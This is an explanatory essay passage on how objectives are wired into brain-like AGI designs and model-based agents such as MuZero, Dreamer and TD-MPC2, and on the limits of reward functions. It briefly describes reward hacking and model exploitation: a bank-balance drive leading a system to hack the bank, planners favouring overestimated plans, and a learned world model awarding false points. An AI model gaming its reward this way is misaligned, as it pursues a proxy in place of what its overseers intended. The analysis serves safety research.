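A flinch needs only a fraction of a second's warning, but a plan may take hours to pay off. Byrnes gets the longer range by sending the output round a loop. Let *ŷ*ₖ(*t*) be the assessor's guess for variable *k*, and *y*ₖ(*t*) the value that the steering subsystem settles on:

$$y_k(t) = \begin{cases} \hat y_k(t) & \text{if the steering subsystem defers} \\ h_k(t) & \text{if it overrides} \end{cases}$$

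Here *h*ₖ is a value that hard-wired circuitry computes. The assessor then learns by shrinking the gap between this settled value and its own guess a moment earlier, with δ at about 0.3 seconds:

$$e_k = y_k(t) - \hat y_k(t-\delta)$$

In Byrnes's example, someone feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. For thirty seconds no innate sensor registers anything good, but the person keeps climbing because the steering subsystem defers to a positive guess, which becomes the actual valence. As long as the subsystem defers and the thought stays the same, the error is zero and nothing changes. When the person puts on the sweater, warmth and softness trigger an override, which is the only way new information about what is good enters the system, and the resulting error corrects the earlier guesses.

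After enough experience, the assessor predicts the next override, however far off it is, whereas critics in standard reinforcement learning predict the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes leans towards thinking that brains predict the next override, partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty.

Learning rules like this one are notoriously slow because they carry value back one time step per attempt, and a holiday a month away is about ten million steps of 0.3 seconds. Byrnes answers that a single thought can last across many steps. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus and still active at the first bite, so one lunch may be enough to link the idea to the food. How fast the method learns then depends on whether the learned model has concepts that last as long as the plan.

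### One pass through the loop

With the pieces in place, the whole cycle is short enough to write down. This is a simplification of Byrnes's diagram, in which all the parts run at once:

```
repeat several times a second:
    thought = propose(senses, memory, last_valence)      # learned

    for each innate variable k:
        guess[k] = assessor[k](thought)                  # learned

    body = read_innate_sensors()                         # hard-wired
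    for each innate variable k:
        if override_rule[k](guess, body):                # hard-wired
            actual[k] = innate_value[k](guess, body)     # hard-wired
        else:
            actual[k] = guess[k]

    for each innate variable k:
        train assessor[k] to predict actual[k] from last_thought
    train propose on sensory prediction errors and on actual[valence]

    if actual[valence] is good: keep the thought and act on it
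    else: discard it and propose another

    last_thought, last_valence = thought, actual[valence]
```

A "thought" here is everything the learned model is doing at a given moment, including perception, memory and planning. Byrnes imagines a fish that comes to a fork in the kelp while swimming home to its cave. The thought of turning off to the reef replaces the thought of the cave for a quarter of a second. If the reef thought scores worse, the thought of the cave returns. The search runs through thoughts one at a time because each occupies much of the same cortex.

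The override rules take the whole scorecard and the body's own sensors as input, so the fixed part can overrule a learned valence guess. For example, suppose an animal has learned to avoid something unpleasantly salty and then becomes short of salt. The valence guess is still negative, but the salt assessor predicts a salty taste and the body's sensors register the shortage. A hard-wired rule can combine these two signals and replace the negative guess with a positive one the first time this happens, without any retraining.

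The rest of the time, the fixed part contributes much less. A reader suggested to Byrnes that in deferring mode, all the information guiding the choice of thoughts comes from the learned assessors, and he replied that this was basically right within the limits of the model. The signal passes through the steering subsystem, which adds nothing to it. A household robot built this way might work for hours between events that its innate sensors could register, and in between, its learned guesses would determine its actions.

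In Byrnes's model, the learning subsystem by itself predicts what will happen and has no preference about it. He traces a hunger striker's wish for freedom to innate drives, just as he does the hunger, and rejects the picture of a rational learner struggling against primitive urges. If he is right, everything a brain-like AGI wants will depend on the code in its steering subsystem, though perhaps through many steps.

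### The spider out of view

The main test of the interface is whether the fixed part can respond properly to something it cannot detect. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives the example of a big spider, which is bad for an animal whether or not the animal can see it. A genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but no innate detector can pick out an unseen spider that the animal has reason to believe is nearby, because that danger shows up only in what the animal believes.

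The two situations do share many concepts, and learning algorithms generalise across such similarities. What matters is whether the generalisation happens before or after the reward signal. Some invented numbers make the difference visible. Let the hard-wired detector give a reward of −10 for a spider in view and 0 otherwise, and let the critic start by treating a hidden spider as nearly as bad, at −8. This is generalisation *downstream* of the reward, because it takes place in a network that learns from rewards. Each time the animal believes in a hidden spider and receives a reward of 0, the critic moves, say, 30 per cent of the way towards that 0:

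$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(0 - V) = 0.7\,V$$

After five occasions the −8 has shrunk to −1.3, and after ten to −0.2. The critic has learned to tell hidden spiders from visible ones, and the easiest way for the animal to deal with a spider is now to close its eyes. If one hidden spider in ten later crawls into view, the critic should instead settle near −1. But the animal then minds the prospect of seeing the spider, so it will still prefer blocking its view to removing the spider.

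In generalisation *upstream* of the reward, a thought assessor's prediction feeds into the reward function. Suppose the innate detector sets a variable called alarm to 1 whenever a spider is in view, and a hard-wired rule issues a reward of −10 times the alarm. An assessor learns to predict alarm from thoughts. The thought of a hidden spider overlaps heavily with the thought of a visible one, so the assessor returns 0.8. The steering subsystem has no evidence either way from its own sensors, so it uses this prediction and sets alarm to 0.8. The rule then issues a real reward of −8, which becomes the critic's target, and the critic's prediction stays at that value.

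| | Spider in view | Spider believed nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the innate detector alone | −10 | 0 |
| Critic at first | −10 | −8 |
| Critic after ten more occasions | −10 | −0.2 |
| Reward with an assessor upstream | −10 | −8 |
| Critic after ten more occasions | −10 | −8 |

The reward in this scheme depends on a belief, whereas the reward functions Byrnes calls "behaviorist" in *Reward Function Design* depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. He uses the same mechanism to explain sympathy for a friend who is far away.

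The assessor is also a trained network, but it doesn't forget the hidden spider as the critic did. The critic was trained toward a target of 0, whereas the assessor's target is its own output while the steering subsystem defers, so it has no error to learn from. If the override rule treated an empty field of view as proof that there was no spider, and set the alarm to 0, the assessor would unlearn the fear just as quickly. The scheme therefore works only if the hard-wired part can distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence of safety.

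Byrnes's own model contains a rule that would sometimes train the assessors wrongly. He retells a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder, and after about fifteen minutes of terror the fear vanished and did not come back. On Byrnes's reading, the brainstem cut the alarm off because nothing was happening, and that override retrained the assessors. This is welcome on a ladder, but the same rule would also calm someone who had sat for fifteen minutes beside a real spider in a box. A smaller problem arises when attention moves on. The alarm guess drops, and the plain learning rule would treat the lower figure as a correction to the earlier one. Byrnes supposes that the brain suspends learning at some jumps of attention, which would help if the suspensions come at the right moments.

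An objection that Byrnes copied into the comments under *Neuroscience of human social instincts* raises the opposite problem, that the mechanism would produce too much fear. When a spider appears in a dark corner, the cortex represents the corner as well as the spider, so the animal should learn to fear both. Ordinary training can correct this if the animal often visits the corner and finds nothing there, but only if those visits trigger overrides towards calm. Such an override would also erase the fear of a hidden spider if it came while the animal was thinking of one. The hard-wired rule would therefore have to time the overrides correctly using very little information, and the spider example does not specify such a rule.

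Other researchers think the downstream kind may be enough. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes an argument that an agent with purely selfish rewards could come to value the good of others, because its latent states for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" lie close together and a learned reward model would generalise from one to the other. Byrnes replies, as in the spider case, that the agent unlearns a want that keeps failing to predict reward. The disagreement depends partly on whether learning ever stops. A lucky generalisation can last indefinitely in a network that developers train once and then freeze, but a brain-like AGI keeps learning, so any later correction could remove it.

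### What a builder would write

The abstract of the preprint version, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, which programmers can fill with whatever they want. The interface involves more than one function. A builder would have to write the learning algorithms and the overall architecture. The builder would also have to specify the innate sensors, the list of variables on the scorecard, a supervisor and an override rule for each variable, and the formula that turns all of these into valence. An automated search might tune some of the numbers, such as the relative strengths of the drives. The world model, its concepts, the plans and the assessors would all be learned.

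In Byrnes's design, the learned part is very large. He points out that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 51 per cent of a chicken's, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 87 per cent of a human's. He takes this as a sign that flexible intelligence needs a much bigger learning part. This fits his expectation that builders could reach AGI with quite a small steering part, perhaps a curiosity drive and a drive to attend to human speech. The speech drive needs only a speech classifier, which is easy to obtain.

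A capable steering system may therefore be simple to write, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a safe one. A drive to increase a bank balance takes a few lines of code and would work well until the system learned to hack the bank. Human social drives look more promising, but they aren't understood in enough detail. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes how one group of hypothalamic neurons produces the sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes would like an equally concrete account of the drive to feel liked or admired. Experiments on rodents have shown that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can coordinate social behaviour, but they haven't shown what algorithm the human versions run.

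Another gap in the design is how some thought assessors would be corrected. Byrnes suggests that builders of an AGI could choose their own assessors, including one for whether a plan involves honesty. Signals from the mouth can correct an assessor for food, but no sensor detects dishonesty. People or another trained network would have to provide those corrections, which would be only as good as the people's knowledge or the network's training.

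The builders of the kitchen robot in the earlier example could give it a hard-wired detector for screams, which are among the cues that Byrnes lists for the human brainstem. An assessor would learn to predict screams from the robot's thoughts, and a plan to carry boiling soup over a toddler would soon score badly, whichever entries of the latent state represented the toddler. This improves on a cost term wired to particular entries. But the detector supervises only predictions about screams, so it would provide no correction if a child were hurt but silent, or if the robot's microphone were off.

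Byrnes doubts that interpretability tools, which are meant to show what the parts of a trained network represent, could replace the supervisor at scale. A builder might use them to find "a person is in pain" in the world model and connect the objective to it. But one concept may take careful study, and a powerful system would have millions, which would keep changing while it ran. A builder who stopped the system for each new inspection would also fall behind a less careful competitor.

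### The same socket in LeCun's design

Trained networks supply much of the fixed module's input in both designs, but they learn to do different things.

| | LeCun | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the fixed part | latent states from perception or the world model | a scorecard from the thought assessors, plus innate sensors |
| Training of that input | to be predictable and informative | the scorecard, to match signals from the fixed part; the sensors, none |
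| Correction when the model changes | none specified | the next override |
| Role of the learned evaluation | the critic's terms add to the hard-wired cost | the valence guess stands unless the fixed part overrides it |

In the earlier example, where the robot arm's temperature and the room's noise level swap places in the latent state, LeCun's hard-wired cost goes on treating noise as heat. Byrnes's heat assessor makes the same mistake at first, but when the arm touches something hot, the thermometer, which doesn't depend on the encoder, triggers an override. After enough of these errors, the assessor learns to predict from the entry that now holds the temperature.

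The correction comes only after the mistake, which is acceptable if the mistake burns an arm but not if it scalds a child. Variables that seldom trigger an override may also stay wrong for a long time without any outward sign, and these are often the ones that guard against rare disasters. Frequent overrides cause a different problem, because training that fits the system's goals too closely to a flawed reward builds the flaws into those goals. Byrnes calls the two sides of this trade-off under- and over-sculpting. Freezing an assessor once it works would avoid over-sculpting, but the model it is attached to would keep changing.

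The two designs also give the fixed part different kinds of authority. LeCun adds the hard-wired and learned terms together, so a large learned term can outweigh a hard-wired one. In Byrnes's design, an override replaces the learned guess completely, but between overrides the guess is used unchanged. LeCun's intrinsic cost scores every predicted state along a plan, whereas Byrnes's steering subsystem receives a few hundred numbers about the plan as a whole, which may leave out a bad moment in the middle.

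The two arrangements are compatible. If engineers continually trained LeCun's small output networks against real sensors, and the intrinsic cost took its input from those networks instead of from the raw latent state, the networks would closely resemble Byrnes's thought assessors. LeCun's design would then have the same protection as Byrnes's for heat, force and battery charge, but it would also have no supervisory signal for human pain.

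## Where the reward sits in MuZero, Dreamer and similar agents

Working agents already contain small output networks of this kind, and in most of them one such network, called a reward head, predicts the reward. During training, the environment supplies the true reward, such as the points in a video game, and the reward head learns to predict it from the latent state. Even if the true reward function is short, fixed and hand-written, the planner may never run it.

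Checking when the reward function's code runs helps show how separate an agent's objective is. In some agents it runs inside the planner and scores imagined outcomes, as LeCun's intrinsic cost is meant to do. In others it runs only during training, and the planner uses the reward head instead. Other agents stop planning after training, and a policy picks every action without using the reward function or the reward head.

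### Planners that run the true reward function

AlphaZero comes close to having a fixed objective inside its planner. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaZero's search as using two components. A simulator applies the rules and updates the board in each imagined game, while a neural network estimates how good a position is and suggests which moves to try. If an imagined game reaches its end, the search uses the simulator's result instead of the network's estimate, so training errors can't change the result of a finished game. Most lines of play stop well before the end, however, and the search then relies on the network's estimate alone.

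Model-predictive control with a known reward works in a similar way. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, give the general form, in which the planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total over *H* steps:

$$\arg\max_{a_{t:t+H}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma^{i} R(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})\right]$$

Here *R* is the reward function itself, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The model can be learned, as long as it predicts states that *R* can take as input. If *R* rewards a robot for keeping a pole upright, the predicted state has to include the pole's angle, in a known place and in known units. *R* can't take a latent state of several hundred unlabelled numbers as input, because the angle has no known place or units in it.

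Reward heads are also common because researchers generally assume that the agent does not know the reward function, as *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) points out. Under this assumption, the agent only receives rewards for actions it actually takes, so it has to predict the reward to score an imagined action.

### MuZero's three functions

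DeepMind's MuZero plays board games and Atari video games without a simulator. Three trained functions take its place:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function *h* is the encoder, and in Atari its input includes the last 32 frames of the game. The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and an imagined action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward, so the world model and the reward head are parts of one network. The prediction function *f* returns a policy **p**, which gives a probability for each move, and a value *v*, which estimates the total future reward.

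The planner is a tree search. It starts from the current state and repeatedly extends a promising line of play by one action, 50 times per decision in Atari and 800 times in board games. A line of *l* actions gets the score

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

If three successive actions have predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and the value network estimates 50 for what follows, the sequence scores about 59.5 with MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997. Trained networks produce both the predicted rewards and the value estimate, and the search doesn't use the game's own score counter.

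The score counter matters in training. MuZero records its games, picks a moment *t*, and runs the model for five steps on the actions that it really took. Training then adjusts all three functions together to lower

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k) \,\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward loss *l*ʳ compares the predicted reward with the actual reward *u* from the game. The value loss *l*ᵛ compares *v* with a target *z*, which in Atari is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest. The policy loss *l*ᵖ pulls the policy towards the move probabilities produced by the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. No term compares the latent state with the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the latent state has no meaning beyond its use in these predictions.

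In chess, Go and shogi, MuZero also has no trained reward head. These games give no reward until the end, so the researchers drop the reward loss and train the value network on the final result. The search has no rule for ending a game and can continue past a checkmate, so the network must learn to keep predicting the same value for the imaginary positions that follow. In AlphaZero, the simulator detects the end of the game and supplies the result.

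None of this hurt MuZero's play. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Across 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041 per cent, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 100. But in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with few and distant rewards, MuZero scored 0 points and the human tester scored 4,753. The game's reward function worked correctly throughout, but a reward head can learn only from rewards the agent has encountered.

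### Practising on predicted rewards

The Dreamer agents use a reward head to train a policy. DreamerV2 was the first agent trained on imagined experience to outperform humans in Atari games, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced its successor, DreamerV3, and applied it to more than 150 tasks without changing its settings.

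DreamerV3's world model learns from recorded experience. One output network, the decoder, has to reconstruct the original input from the latent state, and the reward head has to predict the reward. The world model then produces practice material for the policy and the critic. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward head assigns a reward, and the cycle repeats for up to 16 steps. Training works backwards through this imagined sequence to compute a return for each step:

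$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t \left[\, v_t + \lambda\,(G_{t+1} - v_t) \,\right]$$

Here *G* is the return, *r* the predicted reward and *v* the critic's estimate. The flag *c* is 0 when the world model predicts the end of the episode, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the rest of the imagined sequence and the critic's estimate. The policy learns to favour actions whose return exceeds the critic's estimate. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples actions from this policy without looking ahead. The critic also learns directly from some true rewards, because it trains on recorded sequences as well, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones.

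*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) moved Dreamer 4 further from the true reward. The researchers gave it 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play and no access to the game. The world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions, without any rewards. The researchers then defined 20 tasks, took rewards of 0 or 1 from event labels in the recordings, and trained a reward head on them. In the last phase, they trained a policy inside the world model on the reward head's predictions, while the main network stayed frozen. Because the event labels covered only the human players' recordings, Dreamer 4's own imagined behaviour was scored only by the learned reward head during training.

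In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. The team also built an agent on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained it only to imitate the recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Dreamer 4 also did better with practice in imagination than when its training stopped after imitation, so the predicted rewards must have been fairly accurate for the behaviour that mattered.

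TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots, plans at every step. Its planner maximises

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R_\theta(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q_\theta(z_H, a_H)$$

This resembles the formula for ordinary predictive control, but *R*_θ is now a reward head, *Q*_θ is a critic, and *z* is a latent state.

| Agent | What picks the action | What scores imagined outcomes | Where the true reward enters |
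|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | tree search | the simulator for finished games, a value network for the rest | search and training |
| Predictive control with a known reward | search over action sequences | the reward function | search |
| MuZero in Atari | tree search | reward head and value network | training only |
| MuZero in board games | tree search | value network | training only, as the final result |
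| TD-MPC2 | search over action sequences | reward head and critic | training only |
| DreamerV3 | policy | reward head and critic, while the policy trains | training only |
| Dreamer 4 | policy | reward head and critic, while the policy trains | training only, as labels in recordings |

After MuZero, TD-MPC2 or either Dreamer agent has been trained, disconnecting or editing its true reward function would not change its behavior. People could still inspect the function and argue about it, but the agent no longer uses it. Many of the expected benefits of separation therefore apply to these agents only during training.

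### How rewards decide what the latent state contains

Training a reward head can also change the encoder. In MuZero, the reward prediction error passes back through the dynamics function into the representation function, which changes the latent state. This error is smallest when the prediction is correct, so unlike the cost gradient in LeCun's design, it doesn't push the encoder to make states look better than they are. It also doesn't push the encoder to keep information that past rewards never depended on.

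Grimm and colleagues turned this selectiveness into a principle. Their starting point is the Bellman update, the standard step for evaluating a policy. For a policy π and any function *v* that assigns values to states, it is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

The Bellman update for a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state *s*′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy with a value function. A model can be quite wrong about the world and still be value equivalent to it, provided that its errors never affect these updates.

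Take the robot with the soup again. Suppose that nine times in ten the soup reaches the table, which is worth 10, and otherwise it spills, which is worth 0. Independently of this, the toddler sits under the robot's path half of the time. A complete model predicts both the soup and the toddler. A soup-only model predicts the soup correctly and leaves the toddler out. With no immediate reward and no discount, the updates are:

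| Values | Complete model | Soup-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for a delivery | 9 | 9 |
| 10 for a delivery, minus 20 if the toddler is under the path | −1 | 9 |

As long as only deliveries earn reward, the two models are value equivalent, and training doesn't favor the complete one. After the penalty is added, the plan still scores 9 under the soup-only model, even if the penalty is written perfectly, because that model's states don't include the toddler.

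A model can leave a great deal open in this way. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions, Grimm and colleagues show that the set of equivalent transition models has at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

dimensions, which one can think of as numbers that training leaves undetermined. A world with 100 states and 4 actions needs 39,600 numbers for a full transition model. Ten value functions, together with enough policies to cover all four actions, can leave as many as 36,000 of them free. Only with 100 independent value functions does the bound fall to zero. The researchers present this freedom as an advantage, and for a single task it is one, since a small network should not waste its capacity on the wallpaper. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise recommends such models for disregarding whatever has no bearing on the task of interest.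 The advantage lasts as long as the task does.

MuZero falls short of value equivalence even on its own task. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with those the real environment would give. The predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew over five or ten steps, even for the behaviour that had produced the training data. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were badly wrong about the policies the same agents adopted later.

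He and colleagues also ran the planner without the learned policy that normally steers it towards familiar moves, and replaced the value network with random play. In Cart Pole the search worked to some degree, though much less well than with the true model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. The experiment did not change the reward, but a new reward usually calls for unfamiliar behaviour, which is where the model performed worst.

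These are small games, and He and colleagues warn against applying the result to agents that train their models with additional losses. The result also does not hold for MuZero in every setting. In Go, with its learned policy and value network in place, MuZero's search performed about as well as a search using a perfect simulator, even with about a hundred times more thinking time than in training.

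DreamerV3's reconstruction loss is the sort of additional loss that He and colleagues had in mind. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the gradients from reward and value prediction or those from reconstruction from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. A latent state trained to reconstruct an image of the whole kitchen will probably include the toddler, whatever the rewards have been, although a small figure in the corner adds little to the reconstruction error.

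TD-MPC2 has no decoder, and its latent state is trained to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value. In the multi-task version, a learned code for the current task feeds into all five networks, including the encoder, so the same scene can have a different latent state for each task. The world model handles 80 tasks with a single set of weights, but what it represents still depends on the tasks' objectives.

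### Changing the reward and keeping the world model

If the world model is independent of the objective, researchers should be able to replace the reward and keep the rest. They usually test this by training the world model without any task reward and introducing a task afterwards.

Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), first explores to gain as much information about its environment as it can. Its designers then gave it tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies have to stand, run, balance and so on. It set a new record for solving these tasks zero-shot, meaning without further interaction with the environment. On some of them it was competitive with a Dreamer agent that had trained on the task reward from the start. After a little practice on each task, it eventually matched or outperformed that agent.

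In a more telling experiment, from *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), a simulated two-legged walker spends a million steps in an environment meant for standing, driven by curiosity instead of the standing reward. The researchers then test it zero-shot on standing, walking and running. With input from body sensors, world models trained this way matched or nearly matched an agent trained on the task. For the walker, this also held with camera images. Curiosity worked best of the drives the study compared.

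A second experiment in the same study isolates what the world model contributes. The researchers discard the policy, critic and reward head, keep the world model and the recorded data, and train the missing parts from scratch. The walker gets 200,000 steps to go from standing to running, and an agent in the survival game Craftax gets 500,000. Earlier studies such as Plan2Explore started this stage from a pretrained policy, which made it hard to tell which part had carried the knowledge over.

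These results support the claim that knowledge of the world can remain useful after the objective changes. But the tasks tested were closely related. Standing, walking and running involve the same body on the same floor, so one model of how the body moves works for all three. Turning a cooking robot into a nursing robot would require facts about patients that its latent state may not represent.

The new reward doesn't necessarily stay separate either. *InDRiVE* (2025) describes a similar procedure for driving in the CARLA simulator. After a phase without task rewards, the designers freeze the predictive part of the world model and train a new policy, critic and reward head. The reward head is needed because the policy practises on imagined drives, for which the environment provides no reward. The designers have replaced one hand-written reward function with another, and the agent again learns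 from a trained copy.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, come closer to making the reward fully replaceable. They argue that ordinary neural world models learn latent states tied to the training task. In their design, part of the latent state consists of symbols with defined meanings, and the reward prediction may use only that part. A user can then write a new reward in terms of those symbols, and the agent can adapt to it without further interaction. They report that this generalises much better than purely neural methods. The symbols would still have to cover whatever the new reward refers to.

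Other researchers prepare a whole family of policies in advance and pick one when the reward arrives. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that such a system returns the policy that is optimal for the *projection* of the new reward onto the class of rewards it covers, roughly the nearest reward in that class. Suppose the class contains weighted sums of soup delivered and energy used, and the new reward adds a penalty for endangering the toddler. If her position is uncorrelated with soup or energy, the projection drops the penalty, and the system returns a competent policy for a different objective without giving an error message.

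The reward head can also be frozen while the agent adapts to a changed world. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a variant of DreamerV3 that adapts to new dynamics without receiving rewards. It updates only the part of the world model that predicts the next latent state, and freezes the encoder and the reward head. The reward head therefore keeps receiving latent states from the encoder it was trained with. The robot can learn that its leg now moves differently, but because the encoder is frozen, it can't learn to represent new kinds of observations.

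### Planners that profit from the model's mistakes

A planner picks whatever has the highest predicted score, and an overestimate looks exactly like a good plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this a precise meaning. Write *J* for the total reward that a policy would earn in the real environment and *Ĵ* for the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

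$$\hat J(\pi_1) > \hat J(\pi_2) \quad \text{while} \quad J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2)$$

The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. For a weaker notion of exploitation, it derives a safe horizon, a planning length within which an agent can avoid being exploitable in that sense. The theorem is not cause for much alarm, because a single misranked pair of policies is enough to make a model exploitable, and a planner may never come near that pair.

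*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a learned world model giving a false reward. A policy was playing Detective, a text adventure, with the world model writing the game's replies. In a closet, the policy entered the command to dance as a silly experiment. The world model replied that dancing was impossible there but awarded ten points anyway. The points led the policy to try singing, another command the game did not support. This single episode was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show how quickly a false reward can change what an agent does next. The researchers note that longer imagined games leave more room for errors to build up.

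MuZero's search experiments provide similar evidence. In Go, its play kept improving with more search per move. In Atari, the improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations, and much longer searches made the results slightly worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that this is because the Atari models are less accurate. They did not check whether the longer searches were favouring actions whose value was overestimated, which would be a more worrying explanation.

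Sometimes a planner hardly exploits its model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) introduces an agent that improves its plans by following gradients, and compares predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, the task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright. The differences were quite small over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The researchers credit the short planning horizon and replanning at every step, which give errors little time to accumulate. Acrobot is one simple task, and they concede that their models of other environments may be less accurate, though they found that predicted rewards were generally close to the real ones.

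Builders of the larger agents take precautions that suggest they have met the problem. In DreamerV3, the reward head and the critic initially output zero, because Hafner and colleagues noticed that random initialisation could produce large predicted rewards and delay learning. In Dreamer 4, half of the training sequences show players succeeding at a task. Hafner and colleagues exclude this half from the video prediction loss because it would make the world model too optimistic. They also penalise the policy for differing greatly from what it learned by imitation. TD-MPC2 trains five critics and uses the lower estimate from two picked at random.

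*HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies in imagination, goes after the errors directly. A separate network estimates how far an imagined sequence has drifted into hallucination, and the method scales down the reward accordingly:

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\, R$$

With α at 0.5, an imagined success worth 1 with a hallucination score *H* of 0.8 would receive a reward of only 0.6. The researchers report that this significantly reduces the harm from hallucinated sequences. But the correction relies on another trained network, and an imagined success that this network fails to flag keeps its full reward.

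The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems. Dreamer 4 has a more accurate world model than its predecessors. A human player could complete 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks inside it, against 5 in the best rival model the team tested. But it stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes blur or turn into other items. Many of the agent's milestones consist of obtaining an item, so if a pickaxe wrongly appears in the imagined inventory, the reward head may give reward for it even though the agent never made one.

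## Whether a hand-written objective can express human values

Even a perfect reward head only reproduces the reward that somebody wrote. LeCun's hard-wired cost and Byrnes's steering code both require a person to turn what people care about into a function that returns a number. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured that a suitable function always exists. His *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Researchers have since worked out which goals fit this description, and some ordinary goals do not.

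### A rule for two corridors

Suppose a hospital robot travels down one corridor and then another. It may keep to the left or to the right, and either is fine as long as it does the same in both, so that patients know what to expect. The side it chooses doesn't affect where it goes next. Call its four possible policies LL, RR, LR and RL, with the first letter for the first corridor. If *r*ᵢ(*a*) is the reward for action *a* in corridor *i*, and *d*ᵢ is how much that corridor counts after discounting, then

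$$V(LL) = d_1 r_1(L) + d_2 r_2(L)$$

and likewise for the others. Adding up the two consistent policies gives

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = d_1\,[r_1(L) + r_1(R)] + d_2\,[r_2(L) + r_2(R)] = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

No tuning of the rewards can make LL and RR both score higher than LR and RL. Each of the four rewards counts towards one consistent policy and one inconsistent policy, so the two pairs always have the same total. With rewards of 5 for left and 3 for right in the first corridor, 4 for left and 6 for right in the second, and no discounting, LL and RR score 9 each, RL scores 7 and LR scores 11, so the robot changes sides halfway.

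In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the opposite case, where the agent must choose a different action in each state. They study *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step. They consider three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

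Such cases are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could capture. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment, which nobody has for a hospital.

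The corridor problem can be solved by including in the second corridor's state the side the robot kept to in the first. If the robot then gets a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side and 0 otherwise, LL and RR score 1, while LR and RL score 0. The earlier equation no longer applies because the first choice now affects which state comes next.

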